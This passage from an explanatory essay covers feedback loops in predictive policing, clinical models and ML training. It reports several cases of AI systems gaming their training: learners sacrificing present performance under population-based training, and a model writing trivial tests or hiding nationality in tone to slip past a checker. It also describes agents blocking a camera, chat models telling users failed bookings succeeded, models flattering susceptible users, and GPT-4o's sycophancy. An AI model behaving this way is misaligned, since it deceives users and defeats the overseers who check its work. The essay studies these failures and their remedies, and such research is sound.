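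If the cancer hospital refits its model to the new records, the warning disappears. The forecast for fast-growing tumors becomes 30 percent, so these patients stay below the threshold and go untreated, and 30 percent of them survive. The model is now calibrated, its AUC is still 0.70, and further refits leave it unchanged. The new data contain no sign that survival used to be 50 percent.

Refitting the heart model instead lowers the first group's forecast to 15 percent, which is below the threshold, so doctors stop the drugs and the risk returns to 30 percent. After the next refit, doctors restart the drugs. If each refit uses only the latest records, treatment will switch on and off indefinitely. Van Amsterdam and colleagues leave the question of how to update such models safely to future work. To find out whether a model helps patients, they recommend a trial that gives randomly chosen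 caregivers access to it and compares patient outcomes.

In intensive care, too, a forecast of poor survival can hide later improvement. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a model that could exclude patients with a forecast survival below 10 percent from ECMO, in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. Stem-cell transplant recipients might fall below that threshold. Their survival could then worsen because they would no longer receive ECMO, and if the technology improved, the hospital would not notice that it could now save some of them.

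### What the two loops respond to

In the urn, the records adapt to the crimes that officers find. In the hospital, a frozen model doesn't adapt while doctors' decisions and patients' outcomes change around it, but a refit then adapts it to those outcomes. It is harder to tell whether either loop would adapt differently if the consequences of its answers changed.

With equal crime rates, the urn concentrates patrols although no split finds more crime than any other, so there is nothing to gain. With unequal rates, northern patrols do find more crime, and the department adds each ball *because* a patrol found something. That comes close to Wright's condition, and the urn then works like a crude bandit learner whose payout is recorded crime. If the two crime rates changed places after the 1,950 days, the drift would turn toward the South. But the southern share would need roughly another 46,500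 days, or 127 years, to reach one half. A learner that compared recent crimes found per visit could detect the swap within a year. (PredPol gave more weight to recent crimes, so it would have turned much faster than the urn.)

The urn thus passes a loose version of the adaptation test for recorded crime, over a very long time, but fails it for forecast accuracy. If the city began to score the forecasts against a survey of victims, which counts crimes wherever they happen, the score would worsen as the northern share rose past two thirds. The urn would still add northern balls as before.

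Suppose instead that the hospital's radiotherapy had been shortening the lives of patients with fast-growing tumors, and that 60 percent of them survive without it. Withholding it now helps them, and the AUC falls from 0.60 to 0.55 instead of rising to 0.70. The frozen model gives the same forecasts in both cases. A refit would raise the forecast for these patients to 60 percent, which is still below the threshold, so the same patients go untreated whether the rule harms them and raises the AUC or helps them and lowers it.

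Convergence is therefore poor evidence of a goal. A log in which 80 percent of patrols go north, year after year, could come from an urn with equal rates whose early draws happened to favor the North, from the urn with residents' reports, or from a chief who wants the North heavily policed. Disturbing the system helps only a little. If someone deletes northern records until the share is 60 percent, the share will stay near 60 in the first urn but return to 80 in the urn with reports. The second urn thus has both of Nagel's marks, plasticity and persistence, yet no part of it compares the current share with 80 percent or would find another way to reach 80 percent if the crime rates changed.

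### A goal in the institution

An organization that uses a drifting tool may still have a goal. The cancer hospital wants to treat fewer patients and adopts the rule because the rule has that effect. The deaths are a side effect the hospital has not noticed.

According to the R Street Institute, the sheriff's office in Pasco County, Florida, began using an algorithm in 2011 to flag residents, including minors, as likely future offenders, and repeatedly sent deputies to their homes. Former deputies described an internal directive to pressure these people until they moved away or sued. In 2024 the office settled a lawsuit, acknowledged that it had violated residents' constitutional rights, and agreed to end the program permanently. If the deputies' account is right, the office's leaders set the aim and used the algorithm to identify whom to pressure.

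Without such a directive, the best evidence is how an organization chooses between versions of its tool. The jurisdiction Jabri studied added two kinds of burglary to PredPol's list of crimes in November 2019, and the official in charge told Jabri that the change came about randomly. If the department had instead tried several lists and kept the one that led to the most arrests, it would have been selecting forecasts for that effect, even if nobody had called arrests the goal.

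Keeping a tool for years is weaker evidence of a goal. King and Mertens describe a *credibility feedback loop*, in which people trust a source of forecasts more because its forecasts keep coming true, without realizing that their own use of the forecasts makes them come true. A department could keep sending patrols north for this reason without wanting more arrests there. Showing that it wanted them would require evidence that it would have dropped the tool if arrests had fallen.

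## A short-sighted learner inside a longer selection loop

A police department that kept whichever crime list led to the most arrests would be choosing between versions by hand. Machine-learning developers often automate this kind of choice by training several copies of a model at once and having a program regularly replace the weakest copies with duplicates of the strongest. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested how such a program affects *myopic learners*, which train only on the loss or reward of the current step. The learners often began to give up current performance for better performance later, even though they still trained only on the current step.

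*Auto-induced distributional shift* is a change in a system's future inputs caused by its own outputs. A news recommender can cause it by driving away readers whose clicks are hard to predict, or by changing what the remaining readers like. Either change can raise the recommender's accuracy by altering the audience it has to predict. Krueger and colleagues do not regard such shifts as bad in themselves. A collision-warning system is meant to change its own future data by getting drivers to brake in time.

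### Present, revealed and pursued

An incentive for a behavior is *present* if the behavior would improve the learner's performance. It is *revealed* to the learner if, given enough capacity and training, the learner would come to show the behavior more often than chance. Otherwise, it is *hidden*. The learner *pursues* the incentive if it actually shows the behavior.

The recommender has an incentive to drive readers away whenever some readers are easier to predict than others. The incentive stays hidden if training never connects today's recommendation with who visits next week. Even if the incentive is revealed, the recommender may not pursue it, for example because its network is too small to learn which articles repel which readers. Whether an incentive is revealed depends on the learning algorithm as well as the task, so a developer can reveal one by changing the algorithm without changing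 the loss function.

This makes testing difficult, because a learner that behaves well may just be a weak learner. Krueger and colleagues therefore built tasks so simple that a learner would almost certainly pursue any incentive revealed to it.

The selection program in most of their experiments was population-based training, a method from 2017. Each learner trains as usual in an *inner loop*. After a fixed number of steps, called the interval, an *outer loop* does the following:

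1. It evaluates every learner.
2. It overwrites the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, including their parameters and their settings, such as the learning rate.
3. It randomly perturbs the settings, but not the parameters.

Many other tuning methods choose only settings. Population-based training also copies parameters, so it can preserve a particular behavior directly, and it can do this repeatedly within one training run.

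### A forecast that pays off one step later

In the supervised test, the learner forecasts two random numbers at every step without any information that would help predict them. Both numbers average zero, so zero is the best forecast for each. But if the forecast for the second number is above 0.5, the first number will have no randomness at the next step.

Suppose both numbers normally have a variance of 1. A learner that always forecasts zero has an expected squared error of 1 + 1 = 2 per step. A learner that forecasts zero for the first number and just over 0.5 for the second has an error of about 0 + 1.25 = 1.25 once the first number becomes predictable. Its poor second forecast adds 0.25 to the error at every step but reduces the error on the next first forecast by 1.

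The inner loop moves each forecast toward the number it has just observed. The second number averages zero, so its forecast drifts back to zero, and the update does not include the forecast's effect on loss at the next step. The outer loop scores learners by their loss on the last step of the interval, which includes any reduction caused by earlier forecasts. If a learner's second forecast happens to be above 0.5, the outer loop is likely to copy that learner.

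The inner loop then corrects a mistake that the outer loop favors. If each update moves the forecast 10 percent of the way to the observed number, a forecast of 1 falls below 0.5 after about 7 steps on average. At 1 percent, it takes about 69 steps. The outer loop can therefore also favor a low learning rate, because it preserves the profitable mistake for longer.

### A prisoner's dilemma against one's past self

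The reinforcement learning test is a prisoner's dilemma in which the other player is the learner itself, one step earlier. The rewards are:

| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected at the last step | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated at the last step | 1/2 | 0 |

In either row, defecting earns 1/2 more than cooperating. But it lowers the reward at the next step by 1, because it puts the learner in the upper row instead of the lower one. A learner that always defects earns −1/2 per step, and one that always cooperates earns 0.

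The developers want the learner to defect, so it fails the test if it cooperates. Cooperation stands for any behavior that sacrifices current performance to bring about a more rewarding situation, such as an audience that is easier to predict. A truly myopic learner would not make that sacrifice.

The policy is a single number, the probability of defecting, and the learner doesn't observe its own last action. If it cooperates with probability p, its average reward is

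p − p/2 − 1/2.

The p term is the reward gained from having cooperated one step earlier, and the −p/2 term is the reward lost by cooperating now. The inner loop uses REINFORCE, an algorithm that makes an action more likely the more reward follows it. Krueger and colleagues had it count only the immediate reward, so it responds to the −p/2 and pushes p toward zero. *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether AI systems might fake good behavior during training, explains why the benefit of earlier cooperation doesn't affect the updates. The update favors defection whether the learner starts a step in a good position or a bad one, and no update rewards the policy for having led to the good position.

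Learners passed both tests almost every time without an outer loop, but often failed with population-based training. They failed more often when populations were larger and intervals were shorter. Krueger and colleagues had expected both effects. A larger population is more likely to contain an unusual policy that does well in the long run, and shorter intervals give the outer loop more chances to spread it.

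With an interval of two steps, for example, cooperation can spread. In a population of defectors, one learner starts to cooperate. It earns −1 at the first step and 0 at the second, while the others earn −1/2 at both. An outer loop that compares the latest rewards after two steps will copy the cooperator, but one that compares them after one step will overwrite it.

### Correlation as a second route

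Even so, some populations cooperated when the interval was a single step. The outer loop's horizon then doesn't extend past the inner loop's, so a longer horizon can't explain their cooperation.

Krueger and colleagues describe a case with no inner loop, in which five learners all cooperate and earn 0. One of them switches to defecting and earns 1/2, so the outer loop copies it over a cooperator. At the next step the copy earns 1/2, but the original defector earns −1/2 because it also defected on the previous step. If we continue their example, both defectors then earn −1/2 while the cooperators earn 0, and the outer loop overwrites the defectors one after the other until all five learners cooperate again. This happens because the current reward includes the effect of the last action, and a learner that is cooperating now probably cooperated a step ago.

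They suspected that population-based training fails the test for both reasons, so they ran two control experiments, each with an algorithm to which only one reason applies. In one control, the outer loop used REINFORCE to adjust the learner's parameters to increase total reward over the interval. Learners cooperated only when the interval was longer than one step. A longer horizon is therefore enough to produce the failure, even without population-based training.

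The other control had no outer loop and gave no weight to future rewards. Its Q-learning algorithm kept a running average of the rewards that followed each action. The learner usually took the action with the higher average, but one time in ten it picked at random. In three of five runs, it cooperated 80 to 90 percent of the time.

To see how this is possible, suppose a log of 1,000 steps contains 860 cooperations and 140 defections, and the learner switches from cooperating to defecting 60 times and back 60 times. Sixty of the cooperations follow a defection and earn −1, and the rest earn 0, so cooperating averages −0.07. Sixty of the defections follow a cooperation and earn 1/2, and the other 80 earn −1/2, so defecting also averages −0.07 and doesn't look any better than cooperating. Krueger and colleagues report averages of around −0.07 for both actions in the cooperating runs.

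The result depends on defections coming in clusters. If the learner had scattered the same 140 defections at random, about 120 of them would have followed a cooperation. Defecting would then have averaged about 0.36 and cooperating −0.14, and the learner would have switched to defection. The learner's own rule produces the clusters. An occasional random defection earns 1/2 and raises the average for defecting. Once that average exceeds the average for cooperating, the learner defects several times in a row, earns −1/2 each time after the first, and returns to cooperating.

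This failure depended on how the learner started. Krueger and colleagues had to give it an invented memory of a defection that earned −1/2 and start it in the position that follows cooperation. Without this kind of start, it always learned to defect. With it, 10 of 30 runs ended in cooperation, which persisted when they extended the runs to 50,000 steps. Still, a developer who checks only whether any part of the training counts future rewards would miss this failure.

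Economists have since studied a closely related effect between separate programs. In *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, Banchio and Mantegazza (2022) analyze Q-learners that play a prisoner's dilemma against each other. The learners experiment independently, but their estimates become correlated because each one's payoff depends on what both do. They fall into cycles in which they cooperate most of the time. Banchio and Mantegazza prove that when such programs set prices, the same mechanism can keep prices above the competitive level, even though the programs have no intent to collude and don't punish rivals who cut prices.

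They also identify which algorithms avoid this problem. It arises when a learner updates its estimate of a rarely chosen action more slowly than the others, so that old errors persist. Algorithms that update every action's estimate at the same speed learn to avoid dominated actions, such as cooperation in this game. A learner playing against its past self could update both estimates at the same speed by also recording, after each step, what the other action would have earned. Defection would then come out 1/2 ahead of cooperation at every step, however the learner's defections were spread out.

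### Simulated news readers

To test whether the same thing could happen in something more like a product, Krueger and colleagues simulated a news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article. A small neural network predicts which article a reader will click on and puts it at the top. Readers who like the top article become more likely to return, and every reader becomes somewhat more interested in the topic the site showed them.

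The experiment compared 20 learners under population-based training with 20 learners trained separately, over 20 trials. Every ten steps, the outer loop selected for accuracy by copying learners, without perturbing their settings. With the outer loop, accuracy rose faster, the mix of readers changed faster, and readers' interests changed both faster and more overall. After a few hundred steps, the site had typically lost all but one type of reader.

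Because the simulated readers change whatever the recommender does, a large shift alone proves little. Comparing learners at the same accuracy is more informative. The learners with an outer loop caused less shift than the others below 60 percent accuracy and more shift above it. Krueger and colleagues conclude that only fairly strong learners can exploit the incentive. The pattern also depended on the simulation setup, appearing when the reader types started out about equally common and the mix of readers changed faster than their interests.

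### Moving learners between environments

They proposed *context swapping* as a remedy. Each learner normally has its own copy of the environment, but context swapping moves every learner to the next copy after each step. A learner that invests in a better future then leaves the benefit to whichever learner arrives next.

In the example with five cooperators, this reverses the outcome. A defector arrives in a place that a cooperator has just left, earns 1/2, and moves on. If the next learner to arrive there cooperates, it earns −1 and the outer loop overwrites it with a defector. Within a few rounds all five defect, as the developers wanted.

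Context swapping brought cooperation down to nearly the level of plain learners in both tests, and it prevented the Q-learner from ever cooperating most of the time. The exception was small populations with short intervals, such as ten learners and an interval of one step, where cooperation still occurred up to 20 percent of the time. This may be because the outer loop keeps filling a small population with copies of the same few learners, so a learner often inherits its position from a near-duplicate of itself. Each learner also returns to the same environment every ten steps. Farquhar and colleagues, in the 2022 paper with the ice cream example, point out that swapping therefore only weakens the incentive.

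In the news simulation, swapping did not noticeably reduce the shift under population-based training. The copies of the site start with the same readers but soon diverge, so each swap gives a learner readers whose tastes differ from those it has just learned about. Farquhar and colleagues later repeated the experiment 100 times and found that swapping could even increase the drift in readers' preferences. At first, swapping slowed learning, and preferences drifted less. But training on varied audiences eventually made the recommender more accurate, so it showed readers their favorite topics more consistently, which increased the drift.

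Their own method left the learners in place and slowed the drift without stopping it. In one version, the outer loop scored the learners as if readers still had their original preferences, and accuracy barely fell. Even a recommender that chose articles at random caused some drift. An outer loop can speed up a shift that would happen without it, so the size of the shift in a deployed system is weak evidence that the loop selected for it.

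### Which part is the agent?

The adaptation test gives different results for different parts of this arrangement. Suppose the reward in the prisoner's dilemma no longer depended on the last action. A plain myopic learner would defect, as it did before, so it does not adapt to the delayed effect. A population with a long enough interval would switch from mostly cooperating to defecting. The population together with its selection program therefore adapts to the delayed effect. If developers took a single cooperating learner out of the population and froze it, it would keep cooperating even after cooperation no longer raised later rewards.

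The population also meets Wright's condition, since cooperative policies survive because of how earlier cooperation changed the reward. This holds even when the interval is one step. No learner represents the next step, and the outer loop only ranks scores. If there is a goal here, it is a high score at the moment of evaluation, and the changes in the environment are a means to it.

The Q-learner is a harder case. It has no outer loop, and it would defect if the last action stopped mattering. But it responds to which rewards tend to accompany an action, whatever causes them. Suppose a supervisor gave the bonus whenever cooperation currently had the higher average, regardless of what the learner had just done. The learner could still settle into cooperating most of the time, although cooperating once would no longer bring the bonus. This behavior is closer to persistently crediting rewards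 to the wrong cause than to pursuing later reward.

*Scheming AIs* distinguishes two meanings of "episode" that are easy to confuse. The intuitive episode is the unit developers have in mind, such as one game or one conversation. The incentivized episode is the span of consequences that training pushes a model to care about. Krueger's outer loop made the incentivized episode longer than the intuitive one. The same happens in language models, because training them to predict the next token also rewards internal computation that helps predict later tokens.

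According to the report, outer loops will probably have much less influence than gradient descent in many cases. Researchers who try several algorithms and keep the best also form an outer loop, but the report describes this selection as too weak to matter much for whether AI systems come to fake good behavior. In the 2020 tests, the outer loop often had more influence than the inner loop, but those policies consisted of one or two numbers, so a population of 1,000 could cover nearly every possible behavior. No population comes close to covering the behaviors of a network with billions of parameters, so the outer loop can only choose among those that the inner loop happens to produce.

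### Later work on outer loops and myopic training

Developers have since applied population-based training to much larger models. In *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*, Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026) trained eight copies of a language model in parallel on puzzles, reasoning problems and tasks that require using software. On all four benchmarks, the population did better on average than eight separate training runs with the same amount of computing. Because scores on a small set of validation problems are noisy, the program replaces only copies that fall far behind the best one.

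Xu and colleagues were not testing for hidden incentives, and their setup gives the models little opportunity to exploit one. The validation problems come from a fixed set, so a model's answers cannot make the next evaluation easier. In the 2020 terminology, the incentive is absent, but it would be present if developers scored the copies on live users whom the same copies had already influenced.

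Other researchers have tried to make myopia useful. A myopic learner has no reason to set up a trick that increases its reward later, but it also has no reason to prepare for anything worthwhile. To address this, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose *MONA* (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval), which trains the system on each step separately. The reward for a step includes an overseer's estimate of how much that step will help later, but doesn't depend on what actually happens later.

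In one experiment, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash first wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward for passing the tests also trained the test-writing step, and the model learned to write correct but trivial tests. With MONA, the model received the same rewards, but each step was trained only on its own reward. Its measured reward was lower, but its programs did better on high-quality tests it had not seen.

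In another experiment, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then made a decision from the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow predicted it 70 percent of the time. Under ordinary training, the model learned to encode nationality in the tone of its summary. It described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and a program checking the summaries for mentions of nationality did not detect this. Under MONA, nationality had no effect on the decisions.

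The third setting was a small grid in which an agent pushes boxes into a hole. A camera ends the game after the first box, unless the agent has blocked its view with another box. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) checked the released results for neural-network agents. Agents given ordinary training blocked the camera and scored twice in 91.5 percent of cases, while agents trained with MONA never did. Heath then replaced the ideal overseer with a learned one. The best of these agents also never blocked the camera, but it did the intended task only 11.9 percent of the time, compared with 99.9 percent under the ideal overseer. These trial runs used at most 3,072 training steps, while the original used about a million, so the agents may have learned too little.

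How the overseer forms its judgment is crucial. Farquhar and colleagues tried computing the approval score for the loan summaries by having a frozen copy of the model make the decision and checking the result. Although the training was still myopic, the model again learned to hide nationality in the tone, because the frozen copy responded to it. The approval score had carried the later outcome back into the current step, much as the outer loop did in 2020.

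A system with a short horizon can still have an incentive to influence people, even when no outer loop feeds outcomes back to it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) compares the advice of Krueger and others to keep systems myopic with cases where myopia encourages influence. The advice works in one of its examples, where turning a user into a conspiracy theorist becomes worthwhile only from the third step onward, so a shorter horizon removes the incentive. Clickbait, by contrast, brings the most reward at the current step but loses the site its readers' trust later, so a myopic recommender always chooses it and one with a longer horizon would not. The paper concludes that no choice of horizon is guaranteed to remove every incentive to influence people.

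Farquhar and colleagues likewise offer no guarantee, since a myopic system can arrive by chance at a harmful strategy whose first step happens to look good. Their method also governs only how a model trains, and someone still has to decide which model to keep. In the programming experiment, a team that trained a model with each method and kept the one with the higher measured reward would have chosen the one that writes trivial tests.

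## A chat assistant updated from its users' ratings

In April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, the model behind its chat assistant ChatGPT. Users who tried it before the release liked it, but some of the company's expert testers felt that something was slightly off. OpenAI withdrew it within days because it flattered people and agreed with them too readily, a fault known as *sycophancy*.

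In ordinary conversation, ChatGPT works much like an oracle. Some users rate its answers with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and OpenAI can use these ratings to train the next version.

### The April 2025 update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company updates its models. In the last stage of training, the model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and the update makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals include correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers, and their relative weights affect the result.

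The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One of them added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI initially assessed that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that the ratings probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy.

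A small change in the weight given to user ratings can make training favor agreement over correction. Suppose a correction scores one point higher than an agreeing answer on the main signal but two points lower in user ratings. If user ratings have a weight of 20 percent, the correction scores 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 points higher overall. At 40 percent, it scores 0.2 points lower.

Before the release, OpenAI ran the model on fixed sets of test questions, and the results generally looked good. It also gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test, and they seemed to like it. Some expert testers were concerned about the model's tone and style, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy, and no test in the release process measured it. OpenAI released the model on the basis of the users' reactions and later said this was the wrong call.

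The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and ended the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation. This change removed much of the problem without retraining. On Monday the company began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

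OpenAI published its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on April 29. The company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. That could discourage answers that please at first and disappoint later, but it could also reward a model for making people depend on it.

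In the second account, published on May 2, OpenAI announced changes to its release process. Problems with a model's behavior can now block a release even when A/B tests look good. OpenAI also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even subtle updates.

These accounts are the company's own, and they do not compare the update with and without the ratings signal, so it is unclear how much the ratings contributed. Because the episode involved a single update, it is evidence of what a new reward signal can do in one round of training, but much weaker evidence of gradual drift over many rounds.

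### What single answers could reveal

Some of the bad answers could be recognized from a single exchange. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news item on the update, repeats an example from Bloomberg in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger. ChatGPT supplied them, which was clearly dangerous.

An increase in a model's sycophancy is harder to detect from single answers. Suppose the old version endorses a bad plan 10 percent of the time and the new one 23 percent of the time. A tester who describes 20 bad plans to each version should expect two endorsements from the old one and four or five from the new one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. An A/B test has enough conversations to detect the change, but if it measures only ratings, more endorsements may look like an improvement.

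Sometimes an assistant's sycophancy can't be seen in any single answer. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes earlier research in which 11 models affirmed whichever side of a moral conflict the user took in 48 percent of cases. If a man asks whether he was right to skip his brother's wedding, "yes" may be defensible. The problem shows only when the brother asks too and the assistant also sides with him.

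To find out why the model had changed, an investigator would need the training record, including its reward signals and weights, or an experiment that retrains the model on changed ratings. The model's answers would not have shown the cause, even if the investigator had all of them.

### Training on simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, ran such experiments with simulated users. Most of them used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that had already been through safety training. Other language models played the users and rated the answers. There were four kinds of conversation:

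- In *therapy-talk*, a user wants to do something harmful, such as return to drug use, and rates the model highly for supporting the idea.
- In *booking-assistance*, the model tries to book a ticket and the booking tool fails. The user can't see this, and tends to give a bad rating if the model mentions the error.
- In *action-advice*, a user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Users who go ahead have a good experience in the simulation, and this can raise their later ratings.
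- In *political-questions*, a user's question reveals a political opinion, and the user rewards agreement.

The researchers used an iterated version of KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization), which trains a model on individual answers labeled good or bad. In each iteration, the current model talked with the simulated users, and the researchers selected the conversations with especially high or low ratings. KTO then made answers like those in the highly rated conversations more likely and answers like those in the poorly rated ones less likely, and the updated model began the next iteration.

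Harmful behavior appeared within a few iterations and became more extreme. In booking-assistance, the model told users that failed bookings had gone through, or questioned whether they should travel at all. In action-advice, it left out the risks, and many more users took the harmful action. Larger models from Google's Gemma 2 family, with up to 27 billion parameters, also behaved worse after this training.

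At first, every simulated user rewarded bad answers, which is unrealistic, especially for therapy-talk. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy-talk experiment, making only a minority of users susceptible. Even when only 2 percent were susceptible, the model learned to encourage those users' harmful wishes while still giving appropriate advice to nearly everyone else.

To see why such a small group is enough, suppose encouragement raises a susceptible user's rating by one point and lowers anyone else's by one point. A model that encourages everybody changes its average rating by 0.02 − 0.98 = −0.96, so training suppresses encouragement. A model that can tell the two groups apart and encourages only susceptible users raises its average by 0.02. The other 98 percent of users don't lower the ratings for this behavior, because they rate different conversations.

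The model told the groups apart by details in the users' background descriptions. In two almost identical cases, it gave different advice when only the user's character traits changed. The effect appeared even when the descriptions did not call susceptible users gullible. Any difference that reliably went with their ratings seems to have been enough for the model to distinguish them.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. They first mixed ordinary safety training into every iteration, but harmful behavior fell only a little, even when safety examples made up as much as 75 percent of the data. The mixture improved the model's scores on standard safety tests, so it could give developers false confidence. Those tests missed much of the problem even without the added safety training. Training on user ratings often left sycophancy and toxicity scores about the same, and when 2 percent of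 users were susceptible, the scores did not differ from the original model's.

The second remedy used another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove conversations it judged harmful before training. The researchers tried several versions, including one that trained the model against the removed conversations. Filtering often helped, but no version was best in every setting. In booking-assistance, filtering stopped the false confirmations, but the model learned instead to talk users out of booking, which the filter was less likely to catch.

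The simulated ratings may be less realistic than the training method. Williams and colleagues chose situations in which good ratings and good advice conflict, so the experiments don't show how often the two conflict among real users. They also tried conversations of up to ten steps, where one might expect more elaborate manipulation, but training was too unstable at that length to produce clearly worse behavior than in conversations of one or two steps.

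### Training on real users' reactions

Companies have trained models on the reactions of real users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the heart emoji that people could attach to messages from Meta's chat assistant. About one message in a thousand received a heart. They trained a reward model to predict the chance of a heart and used it alongside existing rewards for helpfulness and safety, weighted 0.7 and 0.3.

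They gave hearts a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3 and tested the three resulting models on live users. The model with a weight of 0.1 received 9.7 percent more hearts than the model that ignored them, and the model with a weight of 0.3 received 28 percent more. At one heart per thousand messages, a 28 percent increase is about three extra hearts per 10,000 messages. The most visible change was a more positive, bubbly tone. Scores for helpfulness and safety fell, and helpfulness fell further when hearts had more weight.

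Users often gave hearts at the end of a pleasant conversation. When training put too much weight on hearts, the model began to repeat closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" A reward model can score such a line highly because hearts and farewells tend to occur together, even if the line doesn't make users more likely to send a heart. Training directly optimizes the predicted reaction, which may differ from the real one.

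In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe a longer series of updates at Meta. They developed 15 versions of a model that plays characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, with the stated goal of increasing user engagement. After each release, they collected new conversations and trained reward models on them and on annotators' judgments. They used the reward models to train the next chat model, then compared that model with the current version in a seven-day A/B test.

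Seven of the eight versions deployed after the public launch increased engagement. The exception was version 12, for which a measure of how much active users engaged fell by 2.9 percent, even though a reward model trained on user traffic had scored its answers higher than those of the previous version 70.7 percent of the time. Version 12 had moved into a range where the reward model's predictions were unreliable. Its emoji use had also jumped. Nie and colleagues afterward treated a win rate above 65 percent as a warning sign.

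Nie and colleagues also found that thumbs-up ratings were unsuitable as a direct training reward. People tended to leave clarifying questions unrated and reward the final answer, or to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common. They connect this with the sycophancy in ChatGPT. They used predicted thumbs-ups only as an additional score for ranking candidate answers in building training sets.

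The weekly comparison is an outer loop with a longer horizon. The researchers trained the model on one reply at a time, but users in the A/B test had up to a week to form habits. If a version made people more eager to return, this improved its result in the test, even though no reward for a single reply had measured it.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports an experiment in which participants discussed a personal conflict with a live model. Those who got a sycophantic version rated its responses more highly and said they were more likely to use it again. They were also more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. A company that tracked only ratings and return visits would miss these last two effects.

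### Selection, round by round

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyzes how far repeated selection can move a model in a simple version of the loop. Its example is the image generator Midjourney, which offers four pictures for each request. Users enlarge the one they like, and the enlarged pictures end up in a dataset that can be used to train later models.

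In the mathematical model, the current generator produces K candidates. A person picks candidate x with a probability proportional to e^r(x), where r(x) is its reward, a number for how much people like it. Developers train the next model only on the picks. If K is very large and the next model reproduces the distribution of picks exactly, then

new probability of x = old probability of x × e^r(x) / (average of e^r over the old model's outputs).

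Each round thus multiplies an answer's probability by e to the power of its reward and then rescales all probabilities to sum to one.

Suppose a chat assistant gives two types of answer. Type A agrees with the user and has reward 1, and type B corrects the user and has reward 0. A rater who sees one of each picks A about 73 percent of the time. At first, 10 percent of answers are of type A. After one round, the share is

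0.1 × 2.718 / (0.1 × 2.718 + 0.9 × 1) = 0.23.

The next three rounds bring it to 45, 69 and 86 percent. No rater has asked for a model that nearly always agrees, and the raters' preference has not grown stronger.

The change is slower with fewer candidates. If raters choose between only two answers each time, the share after four rounds is 36 percent instead of 86. The direction is still the same. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the loop eventually concentrates on the outputs with the highest reward, so the model loses variety.

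They illustrated this with a generator of small images in ten classes, such as airplanes, cats and ships. When an artificial rater favored airplanes, the model was producing almost only airplanes within ten rounds. In a second experiment, the rater favored images that a classifier could label confidently, whatever the class. The class proportions still became increasingly unequal, because some classes are easier to label than others.

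Mixing in original data slows or stops such a drift. If half of each training set in the example comes from the original model, with its 10 percent of agreeing answers, the share of type A answers settles at 34 percent. Mixing is less reliable when some raters are hostile. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) found that a limited amount of real data did not protect a model from choices meant to mislead it.

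Real assistants usually learn from ratings by a different method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers fit a reward model to people's judgments, then train the assistant to score well on it, with a penalty for departing from the original model. Ferbach and colleagues show that, with many candidates, t rounds of selection produce the same distribution as one run of RLHF with a penalty weight of 1/t. Four rounds of selection and one RLHF run with a penalty weight of 1/4 can therefore produce the same model, and nobody could tell from its answers how long the process had taken. With four rounds, though, raters can change their minds partway through.

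### How much do raters prefer agreement?

The example assumed a clear preference for agreement. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, found only a weak one in three datasets of human judgments. In the dataset with the largest effect, people preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5 percent of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9 percent, with ties in the rest. In the dataset with the smallest effect, the difference was 1.5 percentage points.

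The preference for agreeable answers was frequently strongest where the user's claim was valid, so agreement is often correct. When users made mistaken moral or interpersonal claims, the preference varied by dataset. On Chatbot Arena, where members of the public compare models, the more agreeable answer had an advantage of 23.4 points. In a dataset that sampled annotators from five countries to study diverse values, it had a disadvantage of 2.3 points. Sycophancy may therefore depend heavily on who rates the answers and what instructions they have.

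A weak preference can still matter if developers select for it many times. In the dataset with the largest effect, the odds excluding ties were 35.5 to 24.9, or about 1.43 to 1. If these odds applied to type A in the example above, its share would pass one half after seven rounds instead of three.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves that optimization makes agreement with a false claim more common exactly when the average of e^(βr) is higher for agreeing answers than for corrections, where r is an answer's reward and β is the strength of the optimization. This amounts to comparing average rewards when optimization is weak, but a few answers with very high rewards can decide the outcome when it is strong.

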